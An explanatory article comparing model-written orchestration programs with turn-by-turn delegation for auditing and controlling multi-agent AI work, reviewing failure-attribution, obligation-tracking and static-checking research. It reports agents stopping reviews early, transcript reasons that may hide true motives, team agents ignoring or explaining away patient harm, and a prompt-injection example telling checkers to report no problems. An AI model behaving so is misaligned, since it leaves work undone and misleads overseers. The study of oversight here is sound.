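# Whether model-written orchestration code makes multi-agent work easier to audit and control

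## What is the difference between delegating by program and delegating by conversation?

Multi-agent orchestration means dividing a task among several AI agents, starting them, passing results between them and combining what they return. In many systems built since 2023, one AI model does this step by step, assigning a piece of work and reading the result before deciding on the next piece. In 2026 several companies released systems in which the model instead writes a short program that starts the agents and passes results between them. A program seems easier to inspect than a long exchange of messages because people can read it, store it and run it again, but it is less settled whether it makes the work easier to audit and control.

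A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or search the web on its own. An agent is a language model inside a loop of ordinary software. The model writes a request to use a tool, for instance to read a file or run a command. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text in front of the model, which then continues from there. One round of this loop is a turn. The model can only take into account what fits in its context window, a limited stretch of text that holds the user's instructions, the model's earlier output and the tool results so far. Long tasks fill the window, and the software then has to replace older material with summaries. *A harness for every task* (2026), an article by two engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns that each round of summarising loses information, which can include a user's "don't do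 X".

Using more than one agent reduces how much each must hold in its context window. A lead agent divides the task and directs other agents, called subagents, which each have their own instructions, context window and tools. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a subagent normally starts without any of the lead agent's conversation. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the lead agent passes the subagent one prompt and gets back only its final message, so a subagent can read dozens of files and return one paragraph.

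*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji et al., 2026), a benchmark of how well models manage subagents, lists what a lead agent has to do: create subagents, send images and sound to models that can process them, give each subagent only the tools and files it needs, schedule the work, and combine the results into one answer. In the benchmark, the lead agent can do this through individual calls or by writing a program. The jobs are much the same either way, but the lead agent commits to its decisions at different times and records them in different places.

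### Delegation by conversation

*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes an early framework for delegating by conversation, an approach it calls "conversation programming". When one agent receives a message from another, it automatically replies unless a stopping condition is met. The reply may come from a model, a person or a piece of code. The order of work emerges from these messages, and no separate module controls it. In larger groups, a chat manager picks the next speaker and broadcasts that speaker's reply to the others. Much of the process is controlled by plain-language instructions, such as telling an agent to answer "TERMINATE" when all tasks are complete. Developers can also set parts of the flow in Python, such as the maximum number of automatic replies, so even this early design is not purely conversational.

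Later systems often use a hierarchy instead of a group chat. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent coordinates the process and delegates to specialised subagents that work in parallel. In Claude Code, the lead agent calls a tool named Agent, reads the subagent's report in the same turn or a later one, and chooses what to do next. This is delegation by conversation, in which the lead agent decides turn by turn what to assign and the results return to its context.

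### The orchestration program

Delegation by program has a forerunner in research on how a single agent uses tools. Agents usually requested tools one at a time, in a fixed text format, so looking up forty prices took forty requests. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) let the model write Python instead. A loop could then apply the same tools to every input in a single action, and variables could hold the intermediate results. On 82 tasks that typically need several tools, code gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17 models tested. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code and 53.7% with plain-text requests, and took about two fewer turns with code. Weak models gained little, and a few did better with the older formats. All 17 models are long out of date, but the mechanism is still used. If the loop calls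 a function that starts another agent instead of one that looks up a price, the Python becomes an orchestration program, which is code that determines which subagents run, in what order, on what inputs, and what happens to their results.

Claude Code's dynamic workflows, released in late May 2026, delegate by program. According to Anthropic's documentation for the feature, *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the user sets a task and asks for a workflow. The lead agent then writes a JavaScript program and submits it, which in some settings requires the user's approval. Claude Code saves the program to a file and runs it in the background, apart from the conversation. The program can compute and start subagents, but it has no direct access to files or the command line. The subagents read and write files and run commands.

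Three functions start them:

- `agent()` takes a prompt, starts one subagent and gives back its final answer.
- `pipeline()` takes a list and one or more steps, and sends every item through the steps independently. One item can be at the second step while another is still at the first.
- `parallel()` starts a set of tasks together and waits until all of them have finished.

A call to `agent()` can include a schema, which describes the fields that the answer must contain. The software checks the subagent's answer against the schema and has the subagent try again if the answer does not fit. Schemas are useful because ordinary code can easily filter a list on a true-or-false field but cannot do much with a paragraph of prose. The answers stay in the program's variables, and when the program ends, only the value it returns goes into the lead agent's context.

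LangChain and Pydantic have their own versions of Anthropic's design. In the version from LangChain, which makes software for building agents, the model writes JavaScript that calls a function named `task()`. Runkle, Francis and Lovell (2026), in *Introducing Dynamic Subagents in Deep Agents*, illustrate it with a loop that starts one summarising subagent for each page of a 300-page document. They present it as the same idea as Claude Code's workflows. Pydantic's *Dynamic Workflows* describes a Python version in which the developer supplies a catalogue of named agents, each of which appears to the model as a function. Only the value of the script's last line returns to the model's context. The catalogue lets the developer control which agents can be called by any program the model writes.

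### One task in both forms

Take a web application with 40 source files, each containing functions that answer users' requests. Each function should include a permission test, a line confirming that this user may do what the request asks. The task is to find the files where a test is missing, have a second agent try to refute each finding, and report the findings that survive. In the style of Claude Code, the program could look like this:

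```javascript
export const meta = { name: 'permission-audit', description: 'Find missing permission tests' }
const FINDING = { type: 'object', required: ['file', 'missing', 'evidence'], properties: {
  file: { type: 'string' }, missing: { type: 'boolean' }, evidence: { type: 'string' } } }
const VERDICT = { type: 'object', required: ['refuted'], properties: { refuted: { type: 'boolean' } } }
const checks = await pipeline(args.files, file =>
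  agent(`Read ${file}. Does any function lack a permission test? Quote it.`, { schema: FINDING }))
const suspects = checks.filter(c => c && c.missing)
const verdicts = await parallel(suspects.map(s => () =>
  agent(`Read ${s.file} and try to refute this finding: ${s.evidence}`, { schema: VERDICT })))
const standing = suspects.filter((s, i) => !verdicts[i]?.refuted)
return await agent(`Write a report on these findings: ${JSON.stringify(standing)}`)
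```

The lead agent supplies the forty paths as `args.files`. The program starts a checker for each path and keeps the files where the checker found a test missing. It then starts a challenger for each of those files, discards the findings that the challengers refute, and gives the rest to a final subagent to write up. If the checkers flag six files, the run uses 47 subagents, and the lead agent sees one report.

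Directed by conversation, the same audit might go like this:

1. The lead agent calls a search tool and receives the forty paths.
2. It starts ten checkers in one turn, writing a prompt for each.
3. Ten reports arrive in its context. It reads them, suspects two files, and starts ten more checkers.
4. Two further batches follow, if the lead agent keeps going. Its context now holds forty reports.
5. It starts a challenger for each of the six suspected files and reads the replies.
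6. It writes the final report itself.

Nobody wrote the steps in this numbered list beforehand. Suppose a checker in the second batch mentions that every file in one folder gets its permission test from a shared piece of code. The lead agent can tell the remaining checkers, or skip the folder. The program above can't do either, so it gives all forty checkers the same question and relies on the challengers to catch the false alarms. In *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, an Anthropic tutorial with the same title as the documentation, Tuggle and Chan (2026) recommend ordinary subagents for work like this, where the lead agent should adapt its plan as results come in.

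The same freedom lets the lead agent stop early. Anthropic gives the example of a security review that covers 35 of 50 items before the model declares it finished, and Runkle and colleagues mention agents that screen 75 items out of 500. Both examples come from companies promoting the alternative, and neither includes a measurement of how often agents stop early. Runkle and colleagues add that a loop makes coverage a "structural guarantee". The loop guarantees only that the program asks for a checker for each of the forty files, not that the checker reads the whole file or understands it.

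The program above doesn't fully meet even the narrow guarantee. When a subagent fails for good inside `pipeline()` or `parallel()`, Claude Code replaces its answer with `null` and carries on. The line that defines `suspects` discards null values, so if one checker fails, the report covers 39 files without indicating that one is missing. If a challenger fails, the finding it was meant to challenge stays in, as though it had survived. A programmer could spot both faults by reading the program and fix them with a few more lines. A lead agent working by conversation can also lose a file, but there is no text in which to spot that mistake before the agent makes it.

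### What each form leaves on record

Delegation by conversation leaves a transcript containing the lead agent's messages, every subagent's prompt and every final report that came back. Anthropic documents that messages from inside a subagent carry the identifier of the call that started it, so software can reassemble the tree of calls. However, the plan is spread across those calls, so someone who wants to know whether all forty files had a checker has to collect the prompts and count. The lead agent may also summarise what a subagent wrote instead of repeating it in its own report.

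An orchestration program also leaves behind its own text. Anthropic's tool saves each run's program to a file that the user can open or compare with the previous run's, and a progress view shows each subagent's prompt, recent tool calls and result. Pydantic attaches the model's script to the same trace, or record of the run, that holds the agents' activity. A reader needs both the program, which sets out the intended steps, and the trace, which records what happened. For example, the eleven lines above don't show which six files the checkers suspected.

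The program does not hold the whole plan either. Tuggle and Chan had Claude check the ten claims in a fictional company's draft letter to investors against four source documents. Their log shows that the lead agent made five tool calls, four of them to read files, before it wrote its 152-line program. What it learned from those calls could shape the program, and the evidence of what it learned is in the conversation. Tuggle and Chan had specified the order of the stages in their prompt: extract the claims, verify them, challenge the confirmations, write the report.

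The division of records matters more as runs grow. One engineer used dynamic workflows to translate Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from one programming language to another in eleven days. According to Pydantic, this took about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents working at once. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reports that the result was roughly 750,000 lines of code, with two reviewing agents on each file. Anyone checking the work is unlikely to read all of that activity turn by turn. Fifty programs are more manageable to read, provided they describe the work accurately.

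### Who writes the program, and when

Discussions of agent software often run together three arrangements that differ a good deal for an auditor.

| | Lead agent directs turn by turn | Model writes a program for one task | People write the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| What fixes the next step | The lead agent's latest output | The program | The program |
| When the full plan exists as text | Never, unless the lead agent happens to write one | Shortly before the run | Before the system goes into use |
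| Where results wait | The lead agent's context | Variables | Variables or a database |
| Who can review the plan in advance | Nobody | Whoever approves the run, if anyone does | Developers, with time to test it |

*WeaveMX* (2026) sorts current tools into two groups: frameworks in which people write the workflow as code, and open-ended agents that start subagents on demand. It places Claude Code in the second group and has no category for the middle column, where Claude Code now also belongs. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) instead describes two extremes and a middle option. One extreme is a hardcoded program, which runs exactly what its author wrote, and the other is an agent that "can do anything but guarantees nothing". Between them is a program that controls execution and calls the model only at steps that need reasoning. The permission audit fits that description whether a person or a model wrote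 it. Authorship still matters for review, because developers can test their own program over hundreds of runs before they depend on it, whereas a model writes a new program for each task. Anthropic argues for the flexibility of model-written programs on the grounds that a program people write for general use has to handle every edge case and so tends to be generic, while the model can fit its program to the task.

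The columns also overlap. A user can save a program the model wrote and run it again by name, and once it is saved, people can take as long as they like to review it. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents Native Python Object-Oriented Agents* (Furgale, Klingler and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a developer writes some functions in full and leaves the bodies of others as three dots. At run time, the model writes the missing bodies in Python, and that code may start subagents.

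A system can also alternate between programs and conversational turns. *DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a lead agent to choose at each turn whether to answer, use a tool or write a program. The program's output and a trace of every subagent call go back to the lead agent, which may then write another program. In such a system, each program documents one stretch of the work, but the lead agent still decides through conversation what to do between stretches.

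Their results also suggest that having a program doesn't always make the work easier to audit. Before training, the model (Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small one) typically wrote programs that called a single subagent, or several that didn't use each other's results. Only 3.4% of its programs combined parallel and sequential stages, compared with 85.6% after training. A program with only one call puts almost none of the plan into code, so an auditor learns little more from reading it than from reading the prompt.

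### Four claims to test

The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that the main difficulty is now whether the surrounding software can make tool use "safe, auditable, and useful" over long tasks, rather than whether a model can call a tool at all. "Auditable" is usually defined too loosely; here it means that an outsider can establish what the plan was, what the agents did and what a result rests on. Work is controllable if people can limit, stop or change it, and the limits hold. A run can be auditable without being controllable, for example if it is perfectly logged but nobody could interrupt it.

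The case for orchestration programs rests on four claims that compare them with conversations. For the comparisons to be fair, the conversations must have complete traces.

1. **People or software can check the program before it runs.** A static check examines the program's text alone. For the permission audit, it might establish that every path gets a checker, or catch the line that silently drops failed ones.
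2. **People can replay a run.** Replay means reconstructing a past run by feeding its recorded results back in place of live calls. A rerun starts again with fresh calls to the model, and the forty checkers may answer differently the second time.
3. **People can trace results to their sources.** This takes provenance, a record of which inputs, steps and agents produced a result. A reader who doubts one line of the final report should be able to get from it to the file, the checker's evidence and the challenger's verdict.
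4. **The software can enforce rules.** A policy is a stated rule about which actions or flows of data are allowed. One common policy is least privilege, under which each agent gets only the tools and files that its task needs, so a checker could read its one file and change nothing. The hard test is prompt injection: one of the forty files might contain a comment telling any agent that reads it to report no problems, and the agent may obey.

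## How well can delegation by conversation be audited?

Suppose the lead agent in the permission audit directs its checkers by conversation, and the software keeps every message. When a checker reports finding the shared permission test in one folder, the lead agent writes that it will skip the rest of that folder and explains why. An auditor will find the report, the change of plan and the stated reason next to each other, in order, in the transcript.

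An auditor should not trust everything in the transcript. The model's stated reason for a decision is also generated text, and it may leave out what actually drove the decision. The order of messages is also a weak guide to which ones depended on which. The lead agent's fortieth message follows thirty-nine others, and the transcript doesn't mark which of them it drew on. If the lead agent never starts its planned fourth batch of checkers, no message records the omission.

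Researchers have mostly measured how much an auditor can learn from such records by collecting failed runs and asking people or models what went wrong.

### Naming the kind of failure

People can agree quite well on what kind of failure a transcript contains. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 150 traces closely and identified 14 failure modes in three categories. System design problems include agents that repeat steps or lose the conversation history. Misalignment between agents includes conversations that restart for no good reason. Verification problems include runs that end too early and results that nobody checks properly. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The full dataset has more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven frameworks.

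An auditor doesn't need many transcripts to see the broad pattern of failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. A random sample of 50 runs contained every category at the two upper levels, but only about 81% of the specific labels. The rare labels include misreading a tool's output and refusing to revise a view.

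These lists depend on the kind of system that produced the traces. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that Cemri and colleagues worked with agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Some of the failure modes they found, such as lost conversation history, do not arise when each agent holds its own context. New ones appear when agents work for different people and hold private information.

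### Finding the step that caused it

An auditor who knows that a run contains a verification failure usually also wants to know which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) turns this question into a test called Who&When. It defines a decisive error as an agent's action at a particular step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest counts. In the permission audit, a checker might misread a file at step 12, and the lead agent might repeat the mistake at step 30. If correcting either step would have saved the final report, the decisive error is the one at step 12.

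The dataset holds 184 failures from 127 systems. Of these, 126 come from teams that an algorithm assembled, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and their logs run to as many as 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours on the labels, or about 27 minutes per failure. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own first answers as uncertain and settled those by discussion. They also judged what a correction would have changed, without rerunning anything, so some of their labels are debatable.

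In 2025, the best method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. Scores have risen a lot since. In all the results below, the judge did not know the correct answer to the original task.

| | Short logs: agent | Short logs: step | Long logs: agent | Long logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Best 2025 prompting method in each column | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
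| Best 2026 model in each column, prompted directly | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| EMFA (2026) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| DuoTrace with CORRECT (2026) | 72.2% | 58.7% | 72.4% | 31.0% |

The third row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested five commercial models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 long logs, which would make 39.3% equal to 11 logs, so the lead over the last two rows could be luck. None of the tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Results for other methods are hard to compare with these. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) used a different dataset, on which its specially trained model identified the agent at fault in 81.0% of cases and the step at fault in 63.3%.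 *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activations to beat the strongest method it was compared with by 5.65 percentage points on the short Who&When logs and 9.19 on the long ones.

A good automated auditor now names the right agent in roughly seven or eight cases out of ten, but on long logs it still picks the wrong step more than half the time. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found that many predictions on long logs were more than 30 steps off, so a person who read only the steps around the predicted one would often miss the error. That test used a small model, and stronger models may miss by less. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an auditor can blame the wrong step even with a full log.

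DuoTrace, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, learns from successful runs what normal steps look like. It then gives the judge only the most unusual fifth of the steps, with their immediate neighbours. This raised accuracy for all six judging methods they tried, so much of the difficulty of attributing failures seems to come from the amount of irrelevant text.

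*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that reconstructs the missing dependencies. A model first works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. EMFA then traces the wrong answer back through those links, adds any loops in which the agents got stuck, and shortlists up to four possible sources of the error. Finally, a model judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. When a model picked the shortlist directly instead, step accuracy on the long logs fell from 32.8% to 19.0%.

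This result gives some support to orchestration programs, because their code shows part of what EMFA has to reconstruct. The permission audit's code, for example, shows that each challenger receives one checker's evidence. But knowing that step 30 relied on step 12 doesn't show whether step 12 was wrong, and EMFA missed the decisive step in two thirds of the long logs even with the links between steps rebuilt.

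A transcript may also contain evidence of which step failed even when the model judging it names the wrong one. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, on the internal activations of small models as they read the logs. When asked, Qwen 7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while a probe on its activations found it in 47.6%. The probes were trained on labelled failures, so they may partly have learned where failures tend to occur in this dataset.

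Unreliable verdicts can still be useful in aggregate to someone who runs the same system many times. All three of the 2025 methods made many errors on single runs, but they correctly identified the Magentic-One agent that was most often at fault. Aggregate findings are little help to an outsider who wants to contest one result.

### Keeping track of unfinished work

Who&When starts from runs already known to have failed, but an auditor often doesn't know whether a run failed. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, notes that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal. For example, a report on the permission audit could cover only 39 of the 40 files with no sign that one is missing.

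Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation—Obligation Coupling*, argue that ordinary logs are missing something more basic than a good reader. A system may log messages, tool calls and dependencies between tasks, and still have no joint record of what work remains, who is responsible for it and what evidence justified each change in its status. Their system, iCORE, builds that record while the agents work. It has three parts:

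- The cooperation graph, *G*, holds every observable action and everything the actions produced, such as messages, patches and tool results, with links for what produced or used what.
- The obligation graph, *Q*, holds the pieces of work, each with its assignee and one of eight statuses, such as blocked, submitted or accepted. Agents can add new pieces during the run.
- The audit map, *Π*, connects the two. For each change to a piece of work, it gives the action responsible, the type of operation and the evidence, which must pass checks that the developers set before the run.

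In the permission audit, each of the forty files would be an obligation. The entry "file 23 accepted" would have to be traceable to a particular checker and to a validated quotation from the file. If no checker took file 40, its obligation would stay open, and iCORE would not accept the run as complete.

The system's overall quality score for a run is the average of two measures, work soundness and assignment stability. Work soundness is the weighted share of the work for which every claim that matters has a valid chain of evidence. Assignment stability is the weighted share of the work for which no other available agent would have been better by more than a set margin, according to estimates fixed in advance.

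Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested iCORE on structured tasks with teams of three agents and introduced faults such as unsupported claims and poor assignments. The main experiments consisted of 540 controlled runs and 108 runs with a real language model. A monitor with the full record found all the soundness and assignment defects. This result is nearly guaranteed by how the two defects are defined, since both definitions refer to all three parts of the record.

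The more informative comparison is between a monitor that only observes the full record and one that also sends the agents a diagnosis and vets their repairs. The intervening monitor raised final performance, the weighted share of required work that was correct, from 0.638 to 0.789 in the controlled runs and from 0.356 to 0.667 with the language model (the 31-point gain in the abstract). But the monitor that only observes is a weak baseline, because the best of the simpler set-ups, which had only part of the record or none of it, scored 0.671 and 0.495. Against those scores, the gains are about 12 and 17 points. The language model was also tiny (Qwen2.5-0.5B) and chose from a limited set of candidate actions. The experiment makes a reasonable case for keeping such a record, but the figures probably don't carry over to current systems.

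iCORE doesn't require an orchestration program. It sits on top of whatever software runs the agents, including software for free conversation. The program for the permission audit contains a fragment of an obligation graph, namely the list of forty paths and the loop that goes through it. It has no statuses and no test of the evidence beyond its format, and it drops failed checkers without comment. Writing the plan as code therefore closes only part of the gap that Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe.

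### When nobody owns the whole

A record of obligations can only cover those that somebody thought to write down. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams of agents tend to leave out the obligation to make sure that the assembled product is safe. The researchers compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. In the main task, the agents built a classifier to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average. No classifier could meet both goals on the test data, so the agents had to choose between them. The researchers tested five Anthropic models and ran each combination of model and set-up about 30 times.

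Teams made worse choices for the patients than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for the other two models. But capability doesn't explain the pattern. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to balance reducing misinformation against increasing page views, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

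To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a model read every agent's transcript. The model recorded whether anyone tested the finished classifier, whether anyone noticed that it would harm patients, and whether anyone tried to fix it, supporting each answer with a quotation. Agents in the Mythos Preview teams did each of these things less often than the single agent did. Those that noticed harm were also more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else, a pattern psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

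They then tried several remedies. The table shows each remedy's average improvement over the plain team on the sepsis task, and how much of that improvement disappears once a regression controls for testing, noticing and fixing.

| | Extra sepsis cases caught (points) | Share explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) | 74% |
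| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 62% |

The safety lead was responsible for checking the integrated system and was allowed to change any file in it. The group chat let coders raise concerns and helped somewhat with the two strongest models, but it gave no one that responsibility or permission. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work, and neither did having agents review each other's code, even when told to look for safety problems.

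The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the task, and every coder received it. It seems to have worked differently. It hardly changed how often anyone tested the whole classifier, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules. Alone, it helped modestly, and not with every model. Only the combination reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level on the sepsis task, and on the recommender it still left Opus 4.6 short by 8 points. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the recommender results less well; the link was consistent only for Opus 4.7.

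I don't think the experiment is an argument for orchestration programs, because both remedies were ordinary prose, one a role in a prompt and the other a document in a shared folder.

The plain team already resembled an orchestration program more than a discussion, since the manager split the work into eight parts and the coders never messaged each other. A program that divided the work the same way would presumably have the same gap.

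A program does let a reader notice the gap before the run. A reader of the permission audit's code can see that forty checkers each look at one file and that no agent is assigned to test the running application. A written task list with names beside the tasks would show the same gap. A fair comparison is therefore between an orchestration program and a conversation whose lead agent keeps such a list, rather than a bare transcript.

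### What a program may leave out

The best argument for conversation is that it lets a lead agent respond to surprises and explain its response. A programmer can anticipate some surprises with extra branches, but a branch gives the condition for doing something and often not the reason. For example, the code doesn't show whether the author of the line in the permission audit that discards failed checkers meant to discard them or forgot that checkers can fail. When a lead agent receives a failure message in conversation, it can comment on it, and an auditor can read the comment or notice that there isn't one.

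The evidence of agents deflecting responsibility in *Aligning AI Teams* also came from transcripts. The division of labour alone would have shown that eight coders had eight modules, but not that one of them saw the harm and did nothing about it. But subagents run by a program leave transcripts too, provided the software keeps them. The difference is that the lead agent no longer reads the results as they arrive. If nine checkers each mention the same piece of shared code, their remarks go into nine separate variables, and no agent can connect them until the final report, if the program passes them on at all.

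That running commentary makes the record longer, and auditing by transcript works worst on long records. On the longest Who&When logs, which run from 93 to 130 steps, all three of the 2025 methods had close to 0% accuracy. Forty checkers that each make four tool calls would produce 160 steps from those calls alone.

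## What can be checked in an orchestration program before it runs?

A transcript of the permission audit may run to 160 steps or more, but the program that directs it has eleven lines, and would still have eleven if the application had 4,000 files. A static check can catch some mistakes in those lines before the first checker starts.

Compilers and similar tools have checked ordinary code this way for decades. In an orchestration program, they can look for:

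- **type errors**, where one step passes on a paragraph and the next expects a list;
- **missing inputs**, where a step uses a value that no earlier step has produced;
- **unreachable steps**, which no possible run arrives at;
- **deadlocks**, where two agents each wait for a message from the other and neither can continue;
- **ordering errors**, where an action can happen before the review that should precede it.

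Leaving out one word can make an orchestration program report wrong results. In the permission audit, the word `await` before `parallel` makes the program wait for the challengers' verdicts. Without it, the program would look up each verdict before any existed, find nothing, and treat every finding as unrefuted. It would finish without an error and report all six suspected files, whatever the challengers concluded. TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with type checking, would reject this faulty version under its strict settings, because the code treats a promise of future results as a list.

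### Missing and mismatched values

Masoumzadeh, Gallaba and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Generation of Executable Workflows by Foundation Models*, studied how often model-written workflows contain such mistakes. They had GPT-4o-mini write 200 workflows for simulated business users, in a small language of tasks, branches and loops that the model had not seen in training. Two people examined 55 of the workflows by hand and found at least one defect in 48. One defective workflow approves users who are at least 18 and rejects the rest, but its rejection message includes an approval number that only the approval branch produces.

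The researchers sorted the defects into 18 types and built a checker, Timon, for the nine that software can find without running the workflow. Timon draws a graph of the orders in which tasks can run and links each use of a value to the tasks that could have produced it. In the example, no path leads from the approval task to the rejection message, so the approval number has no source.

Timon was tested on 40 of the hand-labelled workflows. Precision is the share of its warnings that were right, and recall is the share of real defects it found.

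| Type of defect | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Value used where no task has produced it | 50% | 71% |
| Value produced but never used | 75% | 100% |
| Value of the wrong type passed on | 37% | 72% |
| Each of the six other types | 100% | 100% |

The six other types include calls to tools that don't exist and calls with the wrong parameters, which Timon can find by comparing the workflow with a list. Some of the perfect scores are based on few or no cases. The sample had no malformed expressions and no files that the software failed to parse, and Timon found only three invented tools. The paper's overall figures of 56% precision and 80% recall are too low. They match the counts for only the first three rows of the table, and pooling all nine types gives about 80% and 93%.

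Timon does worse on missing values because they can depend on numbers that aren't known until the run. In an example from Masoumzadeh and colleagues, one task sets *p* only if *x* is above 10 and *y* is below 5, and a later task uses *p* if *x* is below 15 and *y* is above 0. The workflow works when *x* = 12 and *y* = 3, but when *x* = 5 and *y* = 3, the later task uses a value that doesn't exist. If the real inputs never take those values, a warning would be a false alarm, but nobody can tell from the text of the workflow whether they do. The researchers propose adding a solver that searches for inputs satisfying both conditions. That would rule out some impossible paths, though someone would still have to supply the range of real inputs.

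Defects were also much easier to find than to repair. GPT-4o repaired 286 of the 990 defects that Timon reported, with up to ten attempts at each. When it had to find the defects itself, it repaired only 45.

These models are old, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. *Lean4Agent* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) observes that advanced models now seldom get the structure of a workflow wrong, which makes simple checkers less useful. The remaining errors, including those in how several agents coordinate, are harder to find.

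### Agents that send each other messages

In some systems, each agent runs its own program and sends messages directly to the others. Testing is a poor way to find deadlocks there because they may appear only when messages arrive in an unusual order. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents ZipperGen, a system that rules out deadlocks by restricting what a workflow's author can write. The author describes the work of all the agents in one shared workflow, and software derives each agent's program from it.

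The workflow language has four main statements:

- A **message** names a sender, a receiver and the values that pass between them. The types on both sides must match.
- An **action** is a step that one agent carries out alone. It can be a model call, a tool call or a decision by a person, and the checker looks only at the types of its inputs and outputs.
- An **owned choice** is an if-statement with a named agent that decides which branch to take.
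- An **owned loop** is a while-statement with a named agent that decides whether to go round again.

Bollig and colleagues' main example has a Planner, a human Reviewer, an Executor and an Orchestrator. In simplified notation, it looks like this:

```
act Planner: plan, risky = draft(task)
if risky @ Planner:
    msg Planner(plan) -> Reviewer
    act Reviewer: critique = assess(plan)
    msg Reviewer(critique) -> Orchestrator
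else:
    act Planner: note that nobody reviewed the plan
msg Planner(plan) -> Executor
act Executor: result = carry_out(plan)
msg Executor(result) -> Orchestrator
act Orchestrator: summary = combine(critique, result)
```

The Planner sends a risky plan to the Reviewer and, with nothing left to do in that branch, immediately sends it to the Executor too. The Executor may finish before the Reviewer starts. In that case, if the Orchestrator takes whichever message arrives first, it gets the result before the critique. The Orchestrator also can't determine whether a critique is coming, because the choice of branch is local to the Planner.

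ZipperGen fixes this when it derives the separate programs, a step called projection. For each agent, the software goes through the shared workflow and keeps the statements in which that agent takes part. At each choice, it adds a control message from the owner to every other agent with a part in either branch. The Orchestrator's program then becomes:

```
receive risky from Planner
if risky: receive critique from Reviewer
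receive result from Executor
summary = combine(critique, result)
```

If the result arrives early, it now waits in its queue until the Orchestrator has read the critique. The Reviewer also gets a control message, but the Executor doesn't need one because it does the same thing in either case.

Loops need control messages too. Suppose agent A tosses a coin before each round and stops at tails, while agent B has to do one step per round. B never sees the coin, so A has to tell it after each toss whether there will be another round.

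### Why the agents cannot get stuck

Projection turns every message statement into one send and one matching receive, so no agent waits for a message that is missing from the sender's program. The agent that owns each choice tells the others which branch it took, so a sender and a receiver can't end up in different branches.

The proof is hard mainly because one agent may have started a later part of the workflow while another is still working on an earlier part. Bollig and colleagues prove that the earlier part can always finish in a way that fits the later work already begun, which they call the Zipper lemma. From this lemma it follows that the agent programs are deadlock-free, meaning that every partial run can be extended to a complete one. They also prove that, apart from control messages, the complete runs of the separate programs are exactly the runs that the shared workflow allows.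 Both results were checked in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof.

The guarantee holds for any workflow that passes ZipperGen's checks, including one that a model writes during a run. The model only has to write a valid shared workflow, and projection ensures that every send has a matching receive in every possible order of events. By default, the model can only arrange actions supplied by the developer in a straight sequence, but the developer can also allow branches, loops or new actions.

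Bollig and colleagues tried this with a small arithmetic task. Six models each had to write a workflow that split the calculation (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 ÷ (3 − *x*) among three calculator agents. The whole answer had to be 0 if *x* was 3, which makes the last part a division by zero. Each model had ten runs, with up to eight attempts per run to get a workflow past the checks.

| Model | Runs with an accepted workflow | Runs with the correct answer |
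|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini and two small Qwen models | 0 each | 0 each |

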